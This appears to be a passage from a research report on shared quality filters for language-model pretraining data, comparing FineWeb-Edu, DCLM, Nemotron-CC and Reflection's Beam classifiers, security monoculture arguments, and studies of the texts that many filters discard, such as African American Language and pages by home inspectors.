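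The projection also extrapolates from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times as large. Because of the cost, RefinedWeb was the only filtered version the team compared with unfiltered text as the pools grew, so the projection does not show when unfiltered text would beat DCLM-Baseline, the version that uses a public classifier. Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to be important when computation is scarce. *TBDFiltering* supports this at a more ordinary scale, where Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on a random sample.

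#### The case for repeating good text

Fang and colleagues conclude that filtering helps at any computing budget, which looks like the opposite conclusion. They asked whether a developer who runs out of heavily filtered text should repeat it or switch to a less filtered dataset. DCLM-Baseline holds the top tenth of RefinedWeb's documents, so ten passes through it take about as much training as one pass through RefinedWeb. Their largest model had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens in total.

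Ten passes through DCLM-Baseline gave the better average on 22 tasks, provided the team increased weight decay, which continually pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so limits the damage from repetition. With the usual setting, the model scored 48.9 after ten passes, and doubling the weight decay raised this to 52.3. The same amount of training on DCLM-Baseline text without repeats gave 55.0, so repetition still lowered the score.

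The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Fang and colleagues | Mohri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | The total amount of training | The pool of web pages |
| Alternative to DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb, one pass | Unfiltered text, as many passes as help |
| Distinct DCLM-Baseline tokens per parameter | About 2, with 12.6 billion parameters and ten passes | About 0.014, with 1 billion parameters |
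| Main measure | Average score on 22 tasks | Loss on three collections of text |
| Better choice | DCLM-Baseline | Unfiltered text, for large models after long training |

The most important difference is how scarce the filtered text was. Mohri and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model had less than a hundredth as much of it per parameter, so it exhausted the filtered text much sooner. Fang and colleagues expected that when data is much scarcer than computation, repeating RefinedWeb a few times would probably work better than repeating DCLM-Baseline many times. The choice of measure may also matter, since *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found that filtering can improve task scores without improving prediction. However, Mohri and colleagues' results on three sets of test questions, though very noisy, showed roughly the same trends as the losses.

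The experiments are therefore compatible, but the broad claims drawn from them conflict. Neither team tested anything close to the largest training runs, so "at any budget" and "no filter is best" both go beyond the evidence. Filters will more likely loosen gradually. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, but only about 1 trillion remain after near-duplicates are removed. By a common rule of thumb, a trillion-parameter model needs about 20 trillion tokens. Fang and colleagues themselves expect looser filtering to become more important as budgets grow.

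Looser filters would make shared gaps smaller, but the developers with the most computation would benefit first. Small developers, who have the most reason to rely on public classifiers, would be the last to outgrow them. If computation eventually grew enough for every developer to train on all of Common Crawl, every corpus would include all its useful pages, but the web portions of those corpora would be identical, so the models could still be alike.

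### When uniformity makes systems safer

Computer security experts have argued about monoculture for more than twenty years. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known case against it, at a time when Microsoft Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. It argued that spare computers protect against random breakdowns but not against an attack that works on all of them. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because almost all the computers they reached had the same vulnerabilities. The report concluded that only a mix of systems could stop one attack from reaching everything. Its publisher was a trade association that had long campaigned against software monopolies, but the argument does not depend on who published it.

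Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, replied that this was too simple, and that a monoculture combined with automated diversity was a sensible defence. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, gives the reasoning in full. The document is his report with Birman on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to run nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. They distinguish between three kinds of attack:

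- A configuration attack exploits a mistake in how someone set up a computer. Uniformity helps here, because experts can prepare one setup carefully and lock it down, whereas a varied network is bound to contain some badly configured machines.
- A technology attack exploits a flaw in the software itself. Uniformity makes this worse, because every copy has the same flaw.
- A trust attack uses one compromised machine to reach others that trust it. Variety makes this easier, because the attacker can choose whichever machine has the weakest defences.

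Birman and Schneider's remedy for technology attacks was to vary each copy automatically. Windows Vista, for example, placed parts of the operating system at random locations in memory, so an attack that relied on a particular location would often fail. The defence works only some of the time, and it typically turns a break-in into a crash. It also does not protect against a flaw in a standard that every program must follow. The workshop had no data on how common each kind of attack was, so Birman and Schneider could not show that uniformity would make the Air Force safer overall. They thought it would because they believed configuration mistakes were the main weakness at the time.

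Schneier, one of the seven people behind *CyberInsecurity*, later moved some way towards its critics' position. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still considered monoculture dangerous but listed three flaws in the original argument. First, computers with the same software sit behind different firewalls and have different updates, which is partly why the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, variety is expensive, because staff must learn to secure several systems. Third, two operating systems provide very little variety compared with the hundreds of kinds of potato that farmers grow in South America. More recently, Andrew Plato writes in *Software Monocultures* that the CrowdStrike outage, which crippled Delta Air Lines' flight operations for days, prompted new calls to break up monocultures.

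#### How much of this applies to filters

The point about configuration applies well to data filters. Building a corpus involves many choices that a small team can easily get wrong. For example, using Common Crawl's ready-made text lowered Li and colleagues' average score from 24.1 to 20.7. A developer who uses a carefully tested pipeline avoids many such mistakes.

Attackers can exploit shared filters, as they can shared software. Anyone can download a public classifier, write a harmful page, and revise it until the classifier gives it a high score. The page should then score well wherever developers use that classifier, although other rules and deduplication may still remove it. A popular filter is also a more rewarding target. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology blog, gives this as one of two reasons why common software suffers more from viruses. The second reason, that infections spread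 easily between identical machines, doesn't apply to filters because one developer's filter can't infect another's. A fault reaches developers only when they download the filter or its output, or collect a page that exploits it.

Birman and Schneider's automated diversity is much harder to apply to data filters. Two copies of Windows can arrange their memory differently and still do the same job for the user. A filter's job is to decide which pages to keep, so two filters that always make the same decisions also make the same mistakes, however different their code. Developers gain protection only if their filters make different decisions, and some of those may be worse. A faulty filter is also unlikely to crash. It may produce a slightly different corpus, which nobody will notice unless they check.

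Trust attacks are less of a worry when developers use different filters, because breaking one filter doesn't give an attacker access to another developer's corpus. But if one developer combines several filters and keeps any page that at least one of them accepts, an attacker only has to get past the weakest. Keeping only pages that every filter accepts would prevent this, but it would also discard more useful text.

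Schneier's point about different surroundings holds for developers who run the same classifier on different pools of data with their own rules and cut-offs, but not for those who download the same finished dataset. The security argument also leaves out the useful pages that every copy of a filter discards, a harm that occurs without an attacker.

### The questions that divide the two sides

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts that researchers can check:

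- How many developers really depend on the same few filters, and do they include the makers of widely used models?
- When developers build separate filters, do these discard different useful pages, or mostly the same ones? If they discard the same ones, giving up a shared filter would gain little.
- Does sharing a filter make models more alike than they already are from learning from the same web?
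- How far would a bug or a tampered classifier spread before anyone noticed, and how much would it change the models trained on its output?
- Can developers use different filters, or combine several, without losing more in quality and computing time than the variety is worth?

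## How many developers depend on the same filters

Most developers who publish how they built their training data depend on FineWeb-Edu or DCLM in some way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the most widely used models, disclose too little about their filtering for anyone to say which filters their leading models depend on. Developers can also release a model's weights without disclosing how they filtered its training data. When Marin, a project that develops language models in public, compared one of its models with Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, it noted that it did not know the details of their pretraining mixtures.

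### What developers report using

Several recent models started from text that someone else had filtered. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that took its English web text from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. *Apertus* (2025), about two multilingual models from Switzerland, lists FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb-HQ and DCLM-Edu. FineWeb-HQ is another selection from FineWeb, and Hugging Face made DCLM-Edu by running the FineWeb-Edu classifier over DCLM's already filtered text. *EngGPT2* (2026) also lists FineWeb-Edu, and *IMU-1* (2026), about training small models efficiently, uses DCLM-Edu.

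Other developers did more of the filtering themselves. NVIDIA combined DCLM's classifier with two new ones (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024, *Nemotron-CC*). The Allen Institute for AI trained a new classifier partly on DCLM's examples (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Reflection AI tested both public classifiers and then trained its own, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Model or corpus | Filter for English web text | Relation to public filters |
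|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | FineWeb-Edu and DCLM | Starts from derived datasets, one of them its developer's own |
| *Apertus* | FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb-HQ, DCLM-Edu | Starts from derived datasets |
| *EngGPT2* | FineWeb-Edu | Starts from a derived dataset |
| *IMU-1* | DCLM-Edu, with a stricter cut-off | Starts from a derived dataset and selects by a public classifier's score |
| 8B model (Marin) | DCLM, later Nemotron-CC | Starts from derived datasets |
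| 32B model (Marin) | Nemotron-CC | Starts from a derived dataset |
| Zyda-2, as Su and colleagues describe it | A filtered mix of FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and two other corpora | Starts from derived datasets |
| Nemotron-CC (NVIDIA) | DCLM's classifier and two new ones | Runs a public classifier; the new ones share an upstream |
| *Olmo 3* | A new classifier | Shares an upstream, DCLM's examples |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | A new classifier | Built its own |

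Every entry except Beam depends on FineWeb-Edu or DCLM for text, a classifier, or a classifier's training examples. That is a high concentration, but a list of published recipes probably overstates how common public filters are, because developers can publish a full recipe most easily when its components are already public. The list also gives equal weight to SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and Beam, which has 501 billion.

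### Counting tokens instead of names

A developer can list a dataset in a training recipe but use very little of it. FineMath, a set of mathematical web pages that a classifier selected for their educational value, appears in the recipes for SmolLM3, Apertus, EngGPT2, IMU-1, Marin's 32B model and Olmo 3. Measured by the number of recipes, it is about as widespread as FineWeb-Edu, yet it supplied only 2.6% of Olmo 3's tokens. However, FineMath is the only source of mathematical web pages that *Olmo 3* lists separately, so a gap in it could affect what the model learns about mathematics far out of proportion to its share of tokens.

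The shares are much larger for general web text. Hugging Face reports that web text made up 85%, 75% and 63% of SmolLM3's three training stages. Each figure includes 12% in languages other than English. When the stages are weighted by length, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM together supplied about 70% of the model's tokens.

The published figures for the larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters, give the size of each dataset but not exactly how much of it was used in training. If each of the five training stages drew on its datasets in proportion to their size, the FineWeb-Edu classifier selected about 5.3 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens (36%), and about 63% of those from English web text.

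Slightly more than half of those 5.3 trillion tokens came from a looser version of FineWeb-Edu, which keeps roughly a third of FineWeb instead of a tenth. The plumber's page about the dripping tap scored 1.8, which rounds to 2, so it would get into this version but not the stricter one that Apertus used later. Two developers can therefore depend on the same classifier for the same share of their tokens and still lose different amounts of useful text.

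Relying on a shared filter can also lead a developer to skip a check of its own. The Apertus team trained a classifier to detect toxic text and used it to remove the most toxic 5% of documents in each of nine languages. It exempted FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu because it considered the educational filter selective enough. The toxicity classifier therefore could not remove any toxic pages that the educational filter let through.

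IMU-1's developers used the public classifier with a stricter cut-off. They kept pages from DCLM-Edu with a FineWeb-Edu score above 2.75 in the first stage of training and above 3.2 in the second. A page had to pass DCLM's classifier before FineWeb-Edu's scored it, so either classifier could exclude it.

Marin's 32B model seems to be the most dependent of all. Nemotron-CC supplied 97% of its main pretraining mixture and 68% of the mixture for its final stage, or about 92% of its tokens overall. But Marin used text from every quality level, including the lowest, in roughly the proportions NVIDIA published, so NVIDIA's quality classifiers sorted the pages but excluded few of them. The plumber's page could get in with a low score if it passed the hand-written rules, which NVIDIA waived only for high-scoring pages.

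Marin did inherit rewritten text from NVIDIA. Su and colleagues had a language model, Mistral NeMo 12B, rewrite the pages with the highest and lowest scores, and these rewrites made up 30% of Marin's main mixture. Any other developer that trains on all of Nemotron-CC also trains on text written by that one model.

A developer can change datasets and still depend on the same filter, as Marin did with its earlier 8B model. Marin began to run low on DCLM's text after 3.78 trillion tokens and switched to Nemotron-CC one trillion tokens later. DCLM's classifier was one of the three used to score Nemotron-CC.

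### How Reflection replaced the public classifiers

Beam is the clearest case of a developer that tried the public classifiers and decided against them. Reflection trained the model on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 35% were English web text. The raw pages came from Common Crawl and from commercial and other outside providers. Reflection compared DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers with two of its own on three tests:

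| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection, fastText | Reflection, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural holdout (AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Hand-picked pages (AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Ranking of about 100 pages (Spearman) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random page worth keeping above a random page that isn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The public classifiers did poorly on these measures. On the hand-picked pages, FineWeb-Edu's classifier was barely better than guessing.

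The natural holdout is a sample of ordinary web pages that Reflection kept out of training. Reflection's own judge, a strong language model with a handwritten prompt, determined which of those pages were worth keeping. The same judge had labelled the several hundred thousand pages on which Reflection trained its classifiers, so the test measures how well each classifier predicts that judge. DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers were trained to predict something else, so they would probably have scored lower even if the judge's standard for quality were no better than theirs.

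The hand-picked pages are a partial check on the judge. People at Reflection chose pages that had an unambiguous label and tested particular weaknesses, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. The judge's agreement with these labels was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the set is small and deliberately difficult, so it is weak evidence of how often a public classifier goes wrong on ordinary pages. For the third test, the reference ranking came from another of Reflection's language models.

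Most of the gap in holdout score between DCLM's classifier and Reflection's best, shown in the table, came from the labels used for training. Reflection's first classifier used fastText, as DCLM's does, but was trained on the judge's labels. It scored 0.850 on the holdout, which closes about 72% of the gap. A more powerful type of model accounted for the rest.

#### What 1.35 times the efficiency means

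Reflection relied mainly on a test that took more compute: training language models on the text that each classifier favoured. It used each classifier to sort the same English web corpus into quality tiers, repeated the better tiers more often on a fixed schedule, and trained models of several sizes on the result, so that only the classifier differed in each comparison.

The measure is compute efficiency, which compares the computation two approaches need to reach the same loss. For the baseline, Reflection fits a curve through the results of models of different sizes,

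*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*,

where *C* is the amount of computation, *c* is the loss that remains however much computation is available, and *b* is negative, so that the loss falls as *C* grows. If a new approach reaches loss *L* with computation *C*, its efficiency is

CE = (1/*C*) × ((*L* − *c*)/*a*)^(1/*b*).

The part after the multiplication sign is the computation that the baseline would need to reach *L*. Reflection's averaged 1.35 on general web text with DCLM's classifier as the baseline, so a developer using DCLM's classifier would need 35% more computation to get equally good predictions. Reflection treats differences below 5% as noise.

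This is better evidence than the holdout score, because the judge's labels are not used to calculate the loss. But Reflection chose the validation text, and it tested the classifiers under its own schedule of repetition instead of keeping the top tenth, as DCLM does. The result gives a developer with enough money a good reason to build a new classifier, but it does not show that DCLM's is a poor choice for a developer who cannot afford several hundred thousand labels and a series of test models.

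#### How much to keep

In Reflection's experiments, the best share of text to keep grew with scale. Reflection divided its English web corpus into twenty tiers of equal size, and models did best on the top three tiers at the smallest scale and the top six at the largest scales. The final training run was far longer than any test, so Reflection kept the top nine tiers, or 45% of the tokens. DCLM keeps 10% of documents at the comparable step. A page that Reflection's classifier undervalues therefore has a better chance of being kept, which fits the earlier prediction that filters will loosen as computing budgets grow.

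Hand-written rules mattered even more for technical text. Most pipelines apply them early, but Reflection first set aside pages about mathematics, programming, and science and engineering, and treated each group separately. It then found that the standard MassiveWeb rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each group of technical web text in its final mixture. Those tokens total about 1.8 trillion, or 13% of the distinct text in Beam's corpus.

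MassiveWeb is the web portion of MassiveText, and FineWeb reused some of MassiveText's rules unchanged. FineWeb and the datasets derived from it may therefore lack much of the same technical text, whichever classifier is applied afterwards. The exact loss is uncertain because Reflection measured it on pages that its own filters had approved, using text from its own extractor. But reused rules that remove this much technical text could easily do more harm than a fault in a popular classifier.

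### What remains shared after a replacement

Reflection still used one component that its competitors use. It ran lid-176, a free language identifier made with fastText, to separate English pages from the rest. NVIDIA used the same identifier for Nemotron-CC, and the Allen Institute for AI used it for Olmo 3. If lid-176 mistakes a dialect of English for another language, all three corpora could lose pages written in that dialect, even though their quality classifiers differ.

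The consequences of failing lid-176's check for English would differ between developers. Olmo 3's pipeline drops any page that fails. NVIDIA set a low threshold of 0.3 and also ran a second identifier. Reflection sends pages that fail to its multilingual collection, where another identifier, GlotLID, examines them. Technical pages skip lid-176 because Reflection has already sorted them.

Reflection also borrowed a method from FineWeb-Edu, for which Llama had scored pages from 0 to 5. Reflection used a language model to score thousands of sample pages in each subject area from 0 to 4, and its staff used the scores to choose hand-written rules. Reflection trained the final classifier on keep-or-reject labels instead of these scores. Borrowing the method is less risky than borrowing the ratings, because a new prompt and a different language model can produce different mistakes.

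Olmo 3's classifier has more in common with its predecessor. Its good examples include both of DCLM's sources (the OpenHermes instructions and the Reddit explanations) and two collections of chatbot conversations. Its ordinary examples come from DCLM's version of RefinedWeb. A preference for friendly explanations could easily carry over.

The Olmo 3 team, however, sorts pages into 24 topics and compares each page's score only with those of other pages on the same topic. The plumber's page would not have to outscore pages about science or history, and the classifier alone could not remove every page on a topic.

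Developers can also borrow rules written for another language. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) adapted FineWeb's pipeline, including the rules FineWeb had taken from C4 and MassiveText, to build an Arabic corpus. They trained a small model on the text from each stage. The average score was 34.00% after C4's rules and 33.65% after they added the remaining rules. This small difference may be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that the additional rules helped in Arabic.

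#### Why NVIDIA left out FineWeb-Edu's classifier

A shared upstream source can also cause legal trouble. Su and colleagues tested the FineWeb-Edu classifier for Nemotron-CC but left it out of the final combination because the Llama 3 ratings behind it raised a licence problem. Anyone who looked only at the classifier, and not at the ratings, could have missed this.

NVIDIA addressed this by having two other models, Mixtral 8x22B and its own Nemotron-340B, rate the educational value of pages from 0 to 5. It then trained a new classifier on each set of ratings. This removed any bias peculiar to Llama's ratings. But both models rated the same 460,000 pages that Llama had rated, so any kind of page missing from that sample is also missing from the training data of all three classifiers.

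The excluded classifier, FineWeb-Edu's, also influenced the choice of text extractor and the use of filtering rules. Su and colleagues chose jusText as their extractor partly because it produced 28.6% more tokens from pages that the classifier scored 3 or higher. Using the same classifier, they found that the usual hand-written rules removed 18.1% of such tokens, which helped persuade them to exempt high-scoring pages from the rules. A list of the classifiers in the final pipeline would not show this influence.

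Other developers knew where the ratings came from and used the data anyway. *EngGPT2* names Llama 3 as the source of the ratings and gives the dataset's own licence, which requires attribution. Everyone who uses FineWeb-Edu faces the same licensing question, whichever reading of the licences is right.

### What a sound count would need

A better count would start from the share of each model's training tokens that a component selected, and weight it by how much people use the model. For a component *k*, the total dependence would be

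*D*ₖ = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢₖ,

where *w*ᵢ is model *i*'s share of all use and *s*ᵢₖ is the share of its tokens that *k* selected. Suppose one model depends on a classifier for 90% of its tokens and another for 10%. If people use them equally, the total is 50%. If the first has only 1% of the use, the total is 10.8%. The count would also have to record cut-offs, since Marin's use of every quality level and IMU-1's strict selection are very different kinds of dependence.

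To show which filters they depend on, developers would have to disclose more than the names of their datasets. Hugging Face has published a summary of SmolLM3's training data in a format for EU transparency, with links to DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and FineWeb2. A reader can trace the filters only by following each dataset back to the examples, ratings and rules behind it. A complete disclosure would name the model that labelled the training examples, the source of those examples, the language identifier, the version of each classifier and the cut-off.

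Even Beam's independence is hard to confirm without such details. If another company used the same language model as a judge, or bought pages from the same provider, the two corpora could share gaps even though each company trained its own classifier.

Missing disclosures make it hard to tell how widely a filter is used. Suppose that models with published recipes account for 20% of all use and depend on one classifier for half their training tokens. They contribute 10 percentage points to the classifier's overall share of training tokens, weighted by model use. If the developers behind the other 80% disclose nothing, that share could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

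## Whether different filters have the same blind spots

The two best-known public classifiers keep mostly different pages, so a developer who swaps one for the other gets a very different corpus. Most pages are still missing from both selections, because each classifier discards about nine in ten. And when researchers have tested many filters on one kind of text, such as African American Language, most have been biased in the same direction.

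### Two classifiers on the same pages

While building Nemotron-CC in 2024, Su and colleagues ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers over one Common Crawl snapshot from 2021. Of the 11.36 million pages that at least one classifier rated as high quality, only 10.1% were rated that way by both. FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone selected 35.4%, and DCLM's alone selected 54.4%.

The two selections also drew on different websites. Of the 1,000 sites that supplied the most pages to each, 368 were on both lists. FineWeb-Edu's classifier selected 20,420 pages from thefreedictionary.com, compared with 4,847 for DCLM's. DCLM's selected 64,831 pages from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, compared with 17,853 for FineWeb-Edu's. LiveJournal, a blogging site, came third on DCLM's list, and a fan-fiction archive was also in its top twenty. These differences fit the examples each classifier was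 trained on, which were school-level teaching for FineWeb-Edu's and friendly explanations for DCLM's.

Whether 10.1% is a lot or a little depends on how many pages the two would both choose by chance, and so on the size of the snapshot. In a related experiment on thirteen snapshots, including this one, FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept 8% of the tokens and DCLM's kept 11%. If the same rates held for pages, the 5.18 million pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier chose would imply a snapshot of about 65 million pages. The 7.34 million that DCLM's chose would imply about 67 million. In a snapshot of 66 million, two classifiers that chose independently would agree on

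66 million × (5.18 / 66) × (7.34 / 66) ≈ 0.58 million pages.

They actually agreed on 1.15 million, or twice as many. The effect on what both discard is much smaller:

| Share of the snapshot | Observed | If the choices were independent | If DCLM's classifier had also chosen every FineWeb-Edu page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 1.7% | 0.9% | 7.8% |
| At least one keeps | 17.2% | 18.1% | 11.1% |
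| Both discard | 82.8% | 81.9% | 88.9% |

The classifiers' agreement therefore adds only about one percentage point to the share of pages that both discard. The rest of the overlap comes from how strict the filters are, since any two filters that each reject about 90% of pages will have most of their rejections in common. Two unrelated filters that each kept half the pages would both discard only a quarter of them.

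The total of 66 million is rough because it comes from applying token shares from thirteen snapshots to a count of pages in one. If the snapshot held 50 million pages, the agreement would be 1.5 times what chance gives, and if it held 100 million, it would be three times. In either case, the share that both filters discard would still be within one percentage point of the share expected if they were independent.

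The three classifiers that NVIDIA combined for Nemotron-CC seem to overlap somewhat more than they would if their choices were independent. DCLM's classifier alone kept 11% of tokens, the two new ones kept 9% and 14%, and the combination kept 25%. If the combination keeps whatever at least one of the three would keep, independent choices would have covered about 30%. The two new classifiers learned from the same sample of pages, which may partly explain the extra overlap.

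### What the overlap leaves open

Many of the roughly 55 million pages that both classifiers discard are presumably junk, and losing them harms nobody. The harm depends on the share of useful pages that both discard, which could be almost any value given the overlap figures.

Suppose 12 million of the 66 million pages would be useful to some developer. If every page that either classifier chose were useful, the two together would miss 0.64 million useful pages, a joint failure rate of 5%. If half of the chosen pages were useful, the classifiers would miss 6.3 million, a rate of 53%. The counts of pages that one or both classifiers chose would be the same in both cases, so two filters can disagree about nearly everything they keep and still miss the same useful pages.

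The comparison also starts late in the pipeline. Both classifiers scored the same collection, so the count excludes any page that language identification had already removed. Reflection's finding about hand-written rules and technical text suggests that pipelines whose final filters disagree can still lose a large amount of the same text at an earlier step.

Judging a whole snapshot by hand is impractical, but researchers can run many filters on one kind of text and count how many score it low. The count doesn't give a joint failure rate, because filters with the same average bias can drop different pages. But a shared bias makes joint failures more likely, as with the five filters in the earlier example that all tended to drop chatty pages.

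### Kinds of text that many filters score low

#### Dialect

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested sixteen filters on African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans use. It has its own grammar, in which "he be driving" means he drives regularly. The filters included language identifiers, toxicity classifiers and quality filters, among them FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's.

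The team used an automatic classifier to find web texts with at least a 0.8 probability of being in African American Language. They then compared the filters' scores for these texts with the scores for an equal number of texts in White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the sixteen filters gave the African American Language texts lower scores on average.

The sixteen filters represent far fewer than sixteen independent designs. Seven took their examples of good writing at least partly from Wikipedia or from versions of OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Another four appear to be separate criteria from a single system, QuRating. If the filters were independent and each was equally likely to lean either way, thirteen or more would lean against the dialect only about once in a hundred times, but they have too much in common for that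 calculation to apply.

However, filters that share a source of examples don't necessarily share a bias. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their standard of good writing, but two other filters that combined Wikipedia with books and OpenWebText had the same bias as the majority.

A more serious problem is that many of the texts may not have been in the dialect. Three speakers of African American Language checked texts from C4 that had reached the same 0.8 threshold and found features of the dialect in less than a third of them. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a filter should remove. The thirteen filters may therefore agree partly because they remove the same spam.

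The team also ran the filters on transcribed conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets that were more certain to contain the dialect. Eleven of the sixteen filters scored the conversations highest, and twelve scored the tweets above the lyrics. Most filters therefore rank these sources similarly, but without matching texts in mainstream English, the scores can't show a bias against the dialect. Few transcripts of conversations are available online, so a preference for them would bring little of the dialect into a corpus.

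Using a looser version of the same automatic label, Deas and colleagues classed about 0.03% of the documents in a sample of FineWeb as African American Language, compared with 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu is a filtered subset of FineWeb, so a document with this label was roughly a thirtieth as likely as a typical document to pass the educational filter.

The share was about 0.01% for DCLM-Baseline and 0.12% for RefinedWeb. This comparison is looser because DCLM's builders applied their own version of RefinedWeb's rules to a different pool of pages. It still suggests that both public classifiers remove much of the same small category of text, although they agree on few of the pages they keep. The doubts about the label apply here too.

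#### Occupations and places

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose writing ten filters remove, using 10.3 million websites with an "about" page where the owners describe themselves. They took each owner's occupation, interests and location from that page, then ran the filters on another page chosen at random from the same site. Six of the filters judge quality and four identify English. None of them is FineWeb-Edu's or DCLM's classifier.

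All five of the quality filters that are trained models gave lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, though the relationship was weak. An earlier study, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, found a similar pattern in a replica of GPT-3's filter, which favoured articles by high-school students at larger schools and in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas.

Some of the lost pages are much like the plumber's page about the dripping tap. Lucy and colleagues simulated removing the 10% of pages that each trained filter scored lowest. Four of these filters are classifiers that each compare pages with a different set of good examples. They removed 33%, 31%, 24% and 20% of the pages by home inspectors, who check houses for defects. For all four, homes were also among the five most heavily removed topics.

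If the four classifiers' decisions were otherwise independent, all four would drop about 0.5% of the home inspectors' pages. That is about fifty times the figure for a typical page, but still small, because removing only the lowest tenth is a very loose cut-off. Lucy and colleagues did not report the true figure, which could be as high as 20% if the four mostly dropped the same pages. The classifiers were also more alike than filters from separate developers would be, because the team used the same kind of model and the same sample of ordinary web text for all four.

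The filters differed more in the topics they favoured. Three of the four classifiers were trained on pages linked on Reddit or cited in Wikipedia, and gave high scores to news sites. The fourth, trained on Wikipedia's own text, favoured research and film. The way a developer turns reference text into a score can matter as much as the text itself. The fifth trained filter also uses Wikipedia, but it scores a page by how well a simple language model of Wikipedia predicts it. Its ranking of topics had a correlation of only 0.382 with that of the classifier trained on Wikipedia.

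The four language identifiers agreed much more closely. Their rankings of topics had an average correlation of 0.874, and all four scored pages from Asia lower than pages from any other continent, even after the researchers adjusted for topic and length. One, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe.

There are two reasons for this. The identifiers sometimes mistake English text for another language when it contains local names of people, places or products. Some pages really do contain two languages, and developers usually apply the identifiers to a whole page at a time. Switching identifiers would therefore do little for these pages.

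The filters' shared preferences do not always favour the more powerful. Lucy and colleagues found that the filters generally favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations. They had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors.

Longer pages also scored higher under eight of the nine trained filters, counting both quality filters and language identifiers. This may explain part of the dialect result, since the African American texts from the web were on average about two thirds as long as the mainstream ones. If so, the filters still share a bias, but it is against short texts, whoever writes them.

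#### Harmful text

Filters for harmful text also tend to be biased in the same direction, but they often flag different sentences. Stranisci and Hardmeier (*What Are They Filtering Out?*, 2025) tested five such filters and two quality filters on samples from a 2024 snapshot. They matched the names on each page against a database of 10.8 million people and counted how many mentions of men and women each filter removed. The table combines their separate figures for Western and post-colonial people, weighted by the number of mentions.

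| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Quality filter trained on Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% |
| Quality filter trained on OpenWebText | 44.3% | 33.2% |

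All five harm filters removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, though the gap for Perspective was tiny. Both quality filters removed mentions of men more often. A developer who runs a quality filter and then a harm filter would combine two opposite biases. In these samples, the quality filter's bias would usually be larger because it removes much more.

The three toxicity classifiers are among the few filters whose individual decisions can be compared. Profanity-check also flagged about 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 35.8% of those that the fastText classifier flagged. Even that lower share is far more than chance would produce, since profanity-check flags less than 1% of mentions overall. But profanity-check would keep almost two thirds of what the fastText classifier would remove, even though both remove mentions of women more often than mentions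 of men. Counting how many filters share a bias can therefore overstate how much text they all remove.

Stranisci and Hardmeier did not determine how many of the removals were mistakes. Among sentences about Western women, the harm filters most often removed those about pornographic actors, many of which a developer may well want to exclude. But the earlier study of four harm filters found that such filters can also flag mostly harmless text.

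The two quality filters also had a blind spot of the opposite kind. Both were more likely to keep sentences flagged as harmful than other sentences. The filter trained on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the flagged ones, and the one trained on Wikipedia kept 85% and at least 90%. Some of the flagged sentences were surely harmless, but neither filter can replace a check for harmful text. The Apertus team's exemption from toxicity filtering relied on a different quality filter, so these results don't show that the exemption was a mistake, only that relying on a quality filter in this way needs testing.

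### Using a filter in another language

Developers can also create a shared blind spot by using a filter on text it was never meant to judge. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from English pages. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) tested it on 10,000 Portuguese pages that OpenAI's GPT-4o had rated for educational value, and trained a new classifier on 110,000 other pages with GPT-4o ratings.

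| Classifier, keeping pages rated 3 or higher | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Trained on Portuguese | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

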